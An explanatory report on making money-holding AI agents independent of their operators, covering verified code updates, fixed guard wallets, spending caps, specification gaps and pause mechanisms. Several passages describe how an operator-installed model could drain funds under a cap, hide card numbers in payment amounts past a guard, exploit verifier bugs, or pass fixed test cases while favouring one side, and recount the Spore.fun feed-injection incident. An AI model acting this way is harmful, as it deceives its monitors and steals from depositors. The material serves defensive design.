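Even if an operator can replace an agent's code immediately and without anyone else's approval, a deal with the agent can still be safe if no new code can do what the counterparty fears. Some developers therefore fix certain rules at the start and let the operator install any code that follows them. In the three-question test, these rules determine what no change can ever alter. They apply no matter who writes the code, so they would also restrict an agent that wrote its own upgrades, as Talos's founder hopes Talos will eventually do.

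A system can check new code before running it, as TRUVALT does, or run any code and check each payment the code requests, as the bitcoin wallet PRECOP does.

### Proving that new code meets a specification

*Trust and Verify* (Birgersson, Artho and Balliu, 2025) presents TRUVALT for services that compute on several people's confidential data. Normally, all those people have to inspect the code again after every update. With TRUVALT, they instead inspect a specification once. It states exactly what a function must return but not how to compute it.

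The enclave's measurement covers the specifications, a main program that handles communication, and Dafny, a tool that tries to prove automatically that code meets its specification. The code that does the computing, called the implementation, arrives later as data, so the measurement does not cover it. An update has these steps:

1. The developer sends a new implementation to the enclave.
2. The main program combines it with the fixed specification in one Dafny file.
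3. Dafny tries to prove that every result the code can return satisfies the specification.
4. If the proof succeeds, Dafny translates the code into Python. The enclave seals the translation to disk and uses it from then on.
5. If the proof fails, the enclave rejects the new code and keeps the old.

An update doesn't change the measurement, so an agent built this way would keep its sealed wallet key, but the attestation no longer shows which implementation is running. An approved-code list records each new build publicly, whereas a TRUVALT developer can replace the implementation without anyone noticing. Such a replacement is harmless only if the specification covers everything users care about.

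The paper's simplest example computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The specification gives the definition and requires the result *b* to match it:

fib(0) = 0, fib(1) = 1, fib(n) = fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2)

required: b = fib(n)

Computing values directly from this definition is slow because it repeats the same calculations. The implementation instead starts with the pair (0, 1) and keeps replacing (a, b) with (b, a + b). For n = 6 it goes through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 8), so the answer is 8. The developer writes facts that hold on every pass through the loop, and Dafny uses them to prove the result for all values of n. The loop printed in the paper would return 1 for n = 0 instead of 0, the value in the definition, so Dafny should reject it until the developer handles that case.

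Testing could not replace the proof because, as Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, no finite list of passed tests can establish a claim about everything a program might do. They also cite Turing's result that no method can settle such claims for every program. Dafny will therefore sometimes fail to verify correct code, and TRUVALT may reject a legitimate repair.

#### How well it worked

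Birgersson and colleagues ran TRUVALT in an SGX enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using a virtual machine with two virtual processors and 16 GiB of memory. Dafny verified 747 of the 771 files they gave it from a public benchmark. Verification took about 174 seconds per file inside the enclave and 1.9 seconds outside (geometric means). The researchers attribute the difference to Dafny needing more memory than the enclave could protect at once. Users would notice this delay only during an update.

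To measure speed in everyday use, the researchers timed five functions, including a binary search and two sorting methods, 1,000 times each. The verified code took about 50% longer to run inside the enclave than outside it.

The researchers also tested TRUVALT with two updates. It accepted a new sorting method that met the same specification as the old one. It rejected a vote-counting function in which the researchers had changed one ">" to "≥", so that exactly half the votes would count as a majority.

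The largest test used Dafny-EVM, a 6,900-line model of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which executes Ethereum's smart contracts. Inside the enclave, Dafny verified the model and translated it into Java, and the researchers packaged the result, so the method can handle a substantial program. However, they could not run the project's own tests, because the software that connects ordinary programs to SGX lacked a required function. A virtual machine is also much easier to verify than an AI agent, because it has exact rules.

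### Smart contracts tied to a specification

Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Specification is Law*, applied the same idea to Ethereum contracts in 2022. The contract's creator supplies a specification with the first version and cannot change that specification later. To upgrade, the creator submits new code to a service called the trusted deployer, which uses an automatic verifier to check the code against the specification. If the code passes, the service points the contract's proxy to it. The proxy accepts upgrades only from the service's blockchain address.

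The researchers checked 68 past versions of contracts that implement three common Ethereum standards, and 20 failed. Of the eight failures for ERC20, the main token standard, three only departed from the required format and one was inconclusive. Others were real errors, such as a version from the exchange protocol Uniswap that in one case let a spender move tokens without using up any of their allowance.

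The guarantee covers only calls that finish successfully, so an operator could submit an upgrade whose withdrawal function always fails. No completed call would break the specification, but depositors could not withdraw their money, and the operator could demand payment to restore the function.

The deployer must also be trusted. In 2022 it was an ordinary service, though Antonino and colleagues planned to move it into an AMD enclave. An operator who ran the service or obtained its signing key could point the proxy to any code. TRUVALT avoids this problem by including the verifier in the measurement.

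A later version of the framework lets developers change the specification too, as long as the new one keeps all the old guarantees. They could then fill a gap in the rules without being able to create a new one.

### A fixed guard around a replaceable model

Nobody can yet write a full specification for a language model, but developers can leave the model unchecked and put a small fixed program, called a guard, between it and the money. The guard holds the wallet's keys, and the model can only request payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible.

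*TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution* describes PRECOP, the wallet mentioned earlier that has a 24-hour fallback to human administrators. The model drafts a transaction and sends it to a guard in an Amazon Nitro enclave. The guard replaces part of the draft's description of the coins with its own data, so a false description cannot affect the check. It then runs the spending rules, written in a contract language called Simplicity, and signs only if they return "true". On a bitcoin test network, the check took less than 12 milliseconds.

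An operator could replace the model as often as it liked without changing the guard. But PRECOP's developers stress that the bitcoin network does not enforce the rules. It accepts any valid signature, so someone who extracted the key from the enclave could ignore them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes this as the most dangerous kind of failure, in which an attacker compromises the agent, the rule check and the signing system together. If bitcoin adopted Simplicity, the network could enforce the same rules itself. On Ethereum, a contract that holds the money can already do so.

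The administrators can also bypass the rules after a 24-hour wait. The wait is meant for a failed enclave, but the bitcoin instruction that enforces it counts from when the coins last moved. Coins that have not moved for a day may therefore be available to the administrators even while the guard is working normally. If the operator controls enough administrators, the rules bind it for at most a day, and it may not even have to switch the enclave off.

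A companion version of the wallet gives its owner more power. *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches* explains that the owner's recovery key can take all the money, and the spending script sets no delay. Someone with the right authorisation can also update the rules. So far the check is ordinary Rust code, which lacks the formal guarantees that Simplicity is meant to provide.

These features make sense in a wallet meant to protect its owner from a faulty or manipulated model. *AESP* (2026), a payment system with the same aim, states that agents should be "never economically sovereign". It runs eight checks on each action, but the human owner can raise the limits. Neither system protects a counterparty from the owner. A guard is evidence that an agent is independent of its operator only if the operator can neither change the guard's rules nor bypass it to spend the money.

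### A cap of 1% a day

Suppose an agent manages $1 million of other people's deposits. A permanent contract holds the money and lets the agent send at most 1% of each day's opening balance, and only to listed addresses. The operator can replace the model but not the contract. One listed address belongs to a hosting company that the operator secretly owns.

The operator installs a model that sends this company the maximum every day. It sends $10,000 on the first day and 1% of the remaining $990,000, or $9,900, on the second. After *n* days:

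balance = $1,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ

| Days | Money left | Money taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $970,299 | $29,701 |
| 7 | $932,065 | $67,935 |
| 30 | $739,700 | $260,300 |
| 69 | about $500,000 | about $500,000 |

The operator takes 26% of the deposits in 30 days without breaking the rule. It could truthfully promise that no update can take more than about 26% in that time, but not that it cannot take the money.

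#### What the cap has to count

A limit of 1% per payment would give little protection, because a hostile model could halve the balance by making 69 payments in quick succession. The published check in PRECOP's companion version compares the allowance with the total of a single transaction, so a counterparty should find out whether anything also tracks the number of transactions.

That check also excludes payments of up to 50,000 satoshis (0.0005 bitcoin) to the project's treasury, and it does not appear to count fees paid to bitcoin's miners. A hostile model might therefore waste money on enormous fees, even if it could not send much to anyone in particular.

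Spark, which moves cryptocurrency between blockchains and lending services, uses a limit that refills over time. Its documentation assumes that an attacker may fully control the outside program that directs these movements. The contracts are supposed to keep the money within the system, and the limits are supposed to keep losses reasonable:

available now = the smaller of (refill rate × time since last update + amount left then) and (maximum)

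If the maximum is 1% and the limit refills by 1% a day, an agent that has been idle can spend 1% at once and almost another 1% over the next 24 hours, so the first day's loss could be nearly twice what a reader of the rule might expect. Spark also lets a separate emergency role freeze all activity. Spark's administrators can change the limits, so the limits do not bind them.

#### Who can receive the money and who can leave

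If every listed address belonged to an unrelated supplier, the operator could waste the deposits but would need a supplier's help to profit. If the list included an exchange, the model might buy a worthless token that the operator was selling there. The model could also do harm without sending anything, for example by withholding a payment past a deadline.

The cap should not apply to depositors who withdraw their own money. If it did, withdrawing half the deposits would take 69 days, and the hostile model could use up each day's allowance first. If depositors had a separate way to withdraw at any time, those who noticed the theft and left after three days would lose about 3%.

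### Gaps in the specification

Some of TRUVALT's example specifications constrain the code only loosely. In one, taxi companies want to know how many cars are in each part of a city without revealing where any particular car is. The specification requires the answer to be either 0 or more than 100, but not to be the true count. An implementation would pass if it always returned 0, or if it returned 101 for any area the developer wanted to look busy.

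Such gaps are common. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,910 benchmark functions that Dafny had verified and showed that for 3,323 of them (85%), a program with different results would also pass. One function was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For one ladder, the original program returned 462, but one that always returned 0 also passed.

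The same problem occurs in larger systems. Silva and colleagues describe how researchers disabled the part of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, that stopped it from processing a request twice. The altered program still met its specification. In an agent that pays bills, a similar gap in the specification could lead to double payments. Amaral (2025), in *MutDafny*, manually examined part of a collection of 794 real-world Dafny programs and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

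A loose specification can still be safe. The daily cap deliberately leaves the model free to choose between suppliers, and a counterparty may be happy with any of them. One way to judge a specification is to imagine the worst program that would satisfy it and decide whether that program's behaviour would be acceptable.

Birgersson and colleagues warn that the translated code does not enforce assumptions about a function's input. For example, a developer might tell Dafny to assume that at least 200 people have contributed data, so that an average reveals little about any one of them. The operator could still call the function with one person's data, and the proof would not apply. The specification should instead require the function to return nothing useful if there are too few contributors.

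TRUVALT cannot stop the machine's host from restoring an old implementation. Birgersson and colleagues think this would affect only performance, because every version has passed the same proof. That is true if the specification determines the answer exactly, but if it permits a harmful bug, an operator could restore a version that has it.

### Flaws in the verifier

An operator who writes the new code can design it to exploit a bug in the tool that checks it. In July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences, in the proof language Lean. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's core checker and an independent one accepted it before someone traced it to a bug. Lean's creator said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The notes for Lean's September release list fixes for three such bugs that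 AI-based testing had found (Lean, 2026).

TRUVALT uses Dafny, which, like Lean, is a large piece of software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers have tested Dafny's verifier and compiler with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The essay expresses doubt that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice. That may be right when programmers are honest and a bug has to coincide with an accidental error, but it is less reassuring when the programmer is looking for the bug.

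Repairing the verifier, Dafny, brings back the original update problem. Dafny is part of TRUVALT's measurement, so an enclave with a corrected version cannot open the old sealed data. If the developers add a mechanism for replacing the verifier, whoever controls that mechanism can install a verifier that approves everything.

A smaller checker reduces this risk. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) proposes moving most of the work to a tool outside the enclave, which adds notes to the program that help show it obeys a fixed policy. A small program inside the enclave only has to confirm the notes are correct before it runs the code. A faulty or malicious outside tool therefore doesn't endanger the enclave.

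Unless the developer's text is filtered first, a hostile developer might also be able to get an unproven claim past TRUVALT's prototype without exploiting a bug in Dafny. The prototype inserts the developer's text into a Dafny file, and Dafny's "assume" statement makes it accept a claim without proof. Silva and colleagues ban this statement from their own proofs. Birgersson and colleagues say that a production system should filter out harmful statements, but they built their prototype on the assumption that this has already been done.

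### Leaks through permitted outputs

A program's results can satisfy every rule set for them and still leak secrets. The taxi specification allows any number above 100, so an implementation could return 1,000 plus the area code of a particular taxi. Most people would take the result for a count, but the developer could subtract 1,000 and locate the taxi.

Payments can carry information in the same way. Suppose an agent has access to its users' card numbers and pays ten small bills a day on a public blockchain. A guard checks the recipient and the total, but the model chooses the exact amounts. If it uses the cents to encode two digits per payment, it can publish 600 digits in 30 days, enough for 37 card numbers. The operator could then recover the card numbers just by reading the amounts.

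A guard can make this harder by rounding payments and sending them at fixed times, though the choice and order of recipients would still convey information. Keeping secrets away from the replaceable model is a better protection. For example, the wallet key should stay in memory that only the guard can read. Birgersson and colleagues suggest adding tools that track where confidential information can flow, but the existing Dafny extension for this depends on outdated software.

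### Judgement that nobody can specify

Fixed rules can settle the escrow when payment depends on software tests, but not when the agent has to judge an essay. A specification for judging the essay might require a score from 0 to 100, a decision before the deadline, and payment to either the buyer or the seller. A model that always favours the seller would meet all these requirements.

One response is to have a second model judge the agent's replies. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) include an open-source guard in an enclave's measurement and load the operator's private agent afterwards. Users can verify that the guard checked a reply, and the operator can still change the agent. Running the system in an enclave increased its response times by an average of 34%.

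But in tests by Jin and colleagues, a guard of this kind that looked for unsafe content caught only 54% of it. An operator can also download the guard and experiment privately until a harmful reply gets through, so the researchers warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. They add that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guard, and they suggest preventing this by letting the operator change only the agent's prompts.

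The rules could also allow a new model only if it decides a fixed set of past cases correctly. An operator who knew the cases could train a model to handle them fairly and favour the seller in all others. Keeping the cases secret from the operator would help, but someone else would have to choose and guard them.

If the promise concerns the agent's judgement, it may be better to keep the model fixed and let the surrounding code change. The measurement would cover the model's weights and prompt, and the operator could update only the software that reads submissions and sends payments. A specification can state exactly what that software must do: give the model the complete submission, add nothing, and pay whichever side the model names.

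## How bug fixes and better models weigh against independence

A model or code that nobody can replace protects an agent's judgement from the operator, but it also keeps every fault it started with. How serious this is depends on what goes wrong and on whether stopping the harm requires rewriting the agent or only switching part of it off.

### What goes wrong without updates

Suppose the escrow agent has a bug that lets a seller forge a test result. Only new code can remove the bug, but pausing the agent can stop further losses until that code is ready. Pausing won't help if the bug has already revealed the wallet key, because a thief can then sign payments without the agent. In that case, only a separate contract that holds the money can block those payments.

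Agents also break when other people's systems change. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) note in *Trustless Autonomy* that a company can halt an agent instantly by banning its account or retiring the interface it uses to reach a model. Pausing the agent does not help, because it has already stopped working. It needs new code, or at least a new setting. Meanwhile, its fixed rules may produce the wrong result. If the escrow agent cannot fetch the test results by day 10, it returns the 30 ether to the buyer, and a seller who delivered a working program gets nothing.

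An outdated model causes damage more slowly than an unfixed bug. An agent that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, does not need a provider to keep offering it. Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* therefore recommends running such models under the agent's own control instead of renting access that somebody can revoke. But the model still falls behind newer ones, which rival agents can use to do better work and other people can use to write arguments that trick the agent. A model that resists manipulation today may face much more persuasive sellers in two years. Only a new model fixes this, though a rule written into the first version could limit the harm, for example by halving the maximum deal size every year.

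Harmful behaviour may also appear only after launch. Hu, Liu and Rong describe an incident at Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and create further agents. Attackers filled one agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. Somebody could limit the harm by cutting off the agent's feed or its right to spend, but a lasting fix might require cleaning its memory, filtering its inputs better or changing its model.

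| Problem | What limits the harm at once | What cures it |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A pause, or a block on the faulty function | New code |
| Changed or retired outside interface | Longer deadlines, so that nobody loses money by default | New code or a new setting |
| Outdated model | Smaller deals or fewer kinds of task | A new model |
| Harmful behaviour | A pause, or withdrawal of the permission the agent misuses | New code, memory, prompt or model, depending on the cause |

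### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software flaws are the most urgent reason to update code, and AI is adding to the urgency. PHP is a programming language that some 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on almost any PHP server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Calif said it had used only generally available models and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Attackers with similar knowledge could therefore have made the same discovery.

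The developers tried to keep the flaws secret until everyone could install the fix, but Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that they failed. Rumours spread two days before the release, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Then, according to the PHP Foundation, the security company Chainguard broke the agreement and published software containing the fix early. The foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

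A timelock deliberately creates the same situation, because the new code that outsiders review during the wait also shows attackers where the old code is weak. PHP users could update as soon as the release came out, but an agent behind a 30-day timelock has to either keep running the faulty version or stop for another 30 days.

How dangerous this is depends on how quickly attackers can use what they learn. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix, and reports that mass activity began shortly after its release. Most of these attempts seem to have failed. On 23 October, experts quoted in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) said most published attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Three days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks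 remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses but no widespread exploitation. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers configured to make the attack easy.

Mass exploitation had not appeared by late October, but some targeted attacks had succeeded. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company Dream found 24 compromised firewalls. The attackers had adapted their method to one make of firewall, and most of the break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the fix came out. Even Phala's suggested wait of 24 to 72 hours could therefore give a skilled attacker enough time to break in.

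An agent is in some ways an easier target than those firewalls. If its developers publish the source and a reproducible build, an attacker can practise on an exact copy. A successful attack may also give the attacker direct access to a wallet. But far fewer people search for flaws in one small agent than in PHP, so its bugs may go unnoticed for longer.

One repair may not be enough. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the route. Suppose an agent was exposed to both flaws, and its developers scheduled each repair on the day of the news but had to wait 30 days for it to apply. The first repair would apply on 20 November and the second on 23 December. The agent would have a publicly known hole for 60 of the 63 days between the first report and the second repair.

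Some bugs can wait. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation left another flaw for a routine release because an attack would need a very unlikely combination of settings. But such judgements can become outdated. The foundation had known about one of the two critical flaws since 2024, when nobody knew how to use it to run code. Its security team worked by consensus and could not choose between several unattractive repairs, so the work stalled repeatedly over months. Outside signers on an agent's multisignature wallet could cause the same delay even if they all acted in good faith.

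Developers could show a repair only to a few auditors during the wait and publish it when the wait ends. This would give attackers less time, but depositors would have to trust the auditors instead of reading the code. The PHP leaks also show that such secrets are hard to keep.

### Pausing without rewriting

Cyber agencies in the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline, and the owners of hundreds of websites did so without waiting for the PHP fix. This stopped the danger without any change to the code. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Even if it did, an unnecessary pause usually means some lost business, whereas a hostile update can take everything an agent holds.

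This difference is a reason to let somebody pause an agent quickly even if new code has to wait. A contract that holds the money can enforce the pause by refusing the agent's payments. Removing the agent's build from a dstack list is not enough, because that does not stop a program that is already running.

The operator could still use a badly designed pause to decide who gets paid, by pausing the escrow on day 9 and letting the deadline pass. Suspending the deadline during the pause prevents this. An operator that can repeat the pause indefinitely could lock up both sides' money, so the contract should also limit the total pause time and allow a refund whenever the buyer and seller agree. For an agent that holds ordinary deposits, withdrawals should stay open unless the flaw is in the withdrawal function.

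The limit on a pause cannot be too short either. With a 30-day delay on new code, a three-day pause leaves the agent exposed for 27 days. A 30-day pause covers the whole wait but leaves users without a service for a month. Withdrawing one permission may be better. If the fault affects only payments to new recipients, the contract can block those and let the rest continue. A sensible rule lets anyone trusted with this power tighten a restriction at once but requires the full delay to loosen it.

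A fixed rule can also trigger the pause. A developer told Hu, Liu and Rong that Spore.fun stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. Nobody has to decide, but the rule measures popularity instead of harm, and a large token holder might be able to trigger it by selling.

### An expected-loss comparison

Invented numbers can show how these considerations trade off. Suppose that an agent holds $1 million for a year. There is a 20% chance that somebody finds an exploitable bug and a 5% chance that whoever controls updates would abuse them. Either event would cost the full $1 million unless something stops it. Let *V* be the money at stake, *b* the chance of a bug and *a* the chance of abuse. If a design prevents a share *f* of bug losses and a share *g* of abuse losses, then:

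expected loss = V × [b × (1 − f) + a × (1 − g)]

Bugs in immutable code can't be fixed, but nobody can abuse the power to update it. Suppose instant updates prevent 90% of losses from bugs and none from abuse, while delayed updates prevent 50% of losses from bugs and 90% from abuse, because most people leave before a harmful update takes effect.

| Design | Expected bug loss | Expected abuse loss | Total |
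|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable code | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Instant updates | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Delayed updates | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |

Instant updates do best here because bugs are four times as likely as abuse. To find out when the delay becomes worthwhile, set the two totals equal:

$20,000 + $1,000,000a = $100,000 + $100,000a

a = 80,000 ÷ 900,000 ≈ 8.9%

Above about 9%, delayed updates lose less than instant ones. Immutable code beats instant updates only if the chance of abuse exceeds 18%.

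The ranking depends on assumptions that vary between agents. A small, well-tested program might have only a 2% chance of an exploitable bug. Immutable code would then cost $20,000, instant updates $52,000, and delayed updates $15,000. If depositors cannot withdraw their money, the delay may not prevent any abuse. With the original 20% chance of a bug, delayed updates would then cost $150,000, more than twice as much as instant ones.

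Adding a quick pause changes the result more than shortening the delay might. If the pause let delayed updates prevent 80% of bug losses instead of 50%, total losses under delayed updates would fall from $105,000 to $45,000. Delayed updates would do better than instant ones once they prevented more than 67.5% of bug losses. This assumes that nobody abuses the pause.

#### What the sum leaves out

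The chance of abuse is a fixed number in the formula, but abuse is the operator's choice and can depend on how much there is to steal. An operator who would never steal $10,000 might steal $10 million. Updates can also introduce new bugs, and AI tools may make old ones easier to find each year, so *b* can rise or fall over time.

The sum of expected losses also doesn't show who bears them. When an operator steals deposits, the depositors lose what the operator gains, so an operator that chooses the design to minimize its own expected loss may well prefer instant updates. A depositor with life savings in the agent may care much more about avoiding the worst case than about the average.

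The comparison also leaves out benefits. A better model may attract more business, and a credible promise of independence may lead to deals that nobody would otherwise make. The comparison treats independence only as protection against theft, though people may also value it for its own sake.

### Whether a new model leaves the same agent in place

Replacing an agent's model raises a problem that most bug fixes do not, because the agent may keep its name, wallet and memories while the part that makes its decisions changes completely.

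In Ritual's account of moving an agent between machines, continuity consists of passing the agent's identity, keys and memory intact to a newly attested environment. Hu, Liu and Rong say that an agent's identity and behaviour emerge from its fixed prompts, its memory and its interactions with its surroundings, on top of a fixed pre-trained model. On either account, one could argue that an agent survives a change of model if everything else carries over. But the model determines how the agent interprets its prompt and uses its memory, so two models with the same instructions and records may produce different decisions about whether an essay deserves payment.

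Whether an updated agent is still the same agent therefore depends on why somebody is asking. If the agent owed a seller money before the update, the new version should pay, because it controls the same wallet and has taken over the contract. A buyer who wants to predict how the agent will judge the next essay has more reason to treat it as a new agent.

A long record without theft is evidence about the hardware and the contract, which may not have changed, and about the operator's restraint. It is also evidence about the agent's judgement, but mainly about the old model's judgement.

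Suppose the agent has settled 200 disputes without a fault. If faults were independent and occurred in more than 1.5% of cases, the chance of such a record would be below 5% (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A buyer could therefore reasonably expect a fault rate below about 1.5% in similar cases. That estimate no longer applies once the operator installs a new model.

The buyer can recover some of it by asking an auditor to run the new model on the same 200 cases. If the new model matches the old one every time, the two probably disagree in fewer than 1.5% of similar cases, so a rough upper estimate for the new model's fault rate is 3%. If they differ in ten cases, somebody has to read those ten, because the new model may have decided them better. The buyer learns little from the test if the operator trained the new model on those cases, or if future sellers submit very different work.

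An agent whose wallet address shows two years of honest settlements may have been running its current model for only a week, so the operator should publish the date of each model change next to the agent's record. Someone who trusted the agent because nobody could change it no longer has that reason to trust it, however good the new model is.

### What builders say about updates and intervention

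Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed eight people who had deployed decentralised agents about how they deal with these problems. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They found participants by emailing known developers and through referrals from earlier interviewees. They also transcribed eight public recordings from a 2025 Ethereum summit on AI agents. One researcher coded the material by theme, and the others reviewed the work.

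Trust was the main motive for building these agents. Participants distrusted concentrated power, and one pointed out that an agent's tokens are safer from a sudden sale when no human holds the private keys. But independence did not always rule out updates. A developer at a cloud provider described self-sovereignty as the next level after autonomy, then let customers choose whether a single key, several signers or a DAO's rules would govern updates. An agent fails the independence test if its operator holds that single key.

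Several participants wanted ways to intervene that would not require new code. One suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or high-risk actions. Others noted that cutting off data or interfaces would stop most current agents. But the participant who proposed counselors said it is technically very difficult to show that a stopped agent will never start again. This matters to anyone whose money moves to a successor while the old program may still have a working key.

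One developer believed that their team was legally responsible for its agent because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though the team had not launched the token connected to the agent.

The study helps identify what builders worry about, but it cannot show how common each view is. The researchers found the eight interviewees partly through one another's contacts, so they may hold similar opinions, and some work for companies that sell the technology. The study did not include depositors, who might feel differently about a builder's emergency switch. The researchers also found that builders had not foreseen many of the difficulties before launch, which is a fairly strong argument for keeping some way to respond.

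### Who answers for an agent that nobody can change

Hu and Rong go further in *Sovereign Agents* and argue that removing the power to intervene also removes accountability. Their main question is who can decisively intervene when something "must stop, change, or be ended". They examine this question at six layers: physical cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, the network of hardware providers, the enclave and the agent itself.

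At each layer, people have a good reason to deny responsibility for what happens in the layers above. A cable company does not read the encrypted traffic it carries. A blockchain validator follows the protocol's rules without judging each transaction's purpose. A hardware provider cannot see inside the enclave it hosts. The agent itself makes the decision, but the law does not recognise it as a person who can be sued or punished. According to Hu and Rong, earlier writers on responsibility for AI worried about whom to blame but usually assumed that somebody could still switch the system off.

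The argument is strong for an agent with copies on many independent machines and no update path, but weaker for most agents that exist today, because a host can unplug an enclave without seeing inside it and an outside model provider can close an account. Hu and Rong cite Spore.fun as a case where even the developers cannot terminate a running agent, but the developer in the earlier interview study described Spore.fun's automatic stop rule. Both accounts can be true if the developers cannot trigger that rule themselves. They still chose the rule, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for how well it works.

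Giving up control is itself a decision. An operator who launches an agent that handles other people's money and can never be stopped knows that it may contain serious bugs, and could be answerable for taking that risk even without any power over what the agent does later. Hu and Rong allow for something like this when they mention "moral entanglement", the idea that people can bear responsibility for an agent's later actions without directing it day to day. Holding the operator responsible may compensate victims, but it does not stop an agent that is still doing harm.

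### Keeping a human route for correction

The best reason to keep an agent correctable is that its builders cannot foresee everything. Even Ritual, a company that wants agents to act and persist under their own control, writes that "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system". The company treats the ability to revoke compromised software as part of making an autonomous agent safe to use.

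Code updates can threaten an agent's independence because the procedure honest signers use to fix a bug also works for signers acting under a bribe, a threat or an unjust court order. An emergency route can also attract attackers, because whoever controls it has more power than an ordinary user. Hu, Liu and Rong argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of an agent that requires no trust in people. They are right about a switch that lets the operator install new code. Letting an outsider pause payments and permit refunds is a much smaller concession, since the outsider can't take the money or decide who deserves it.

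Hu and Rong want infrastructure that resists arbitrary interference but still responds to legitimate demands, and they leave open how to distinguish the two. Distinguishing them may not always be necessary. If a correction can only pause an escrow and return deposits, a mistaken or dishonest one does limited damage, so judging the motive correctly matters less. Limiting corrections to a pause does not work for an agent that publishes documents a government wants to suppress. Even a short pause may be the interference its readers fear, and protecting them from it means accepting that nobody can stop the agent when it publishes something false or dangerous.
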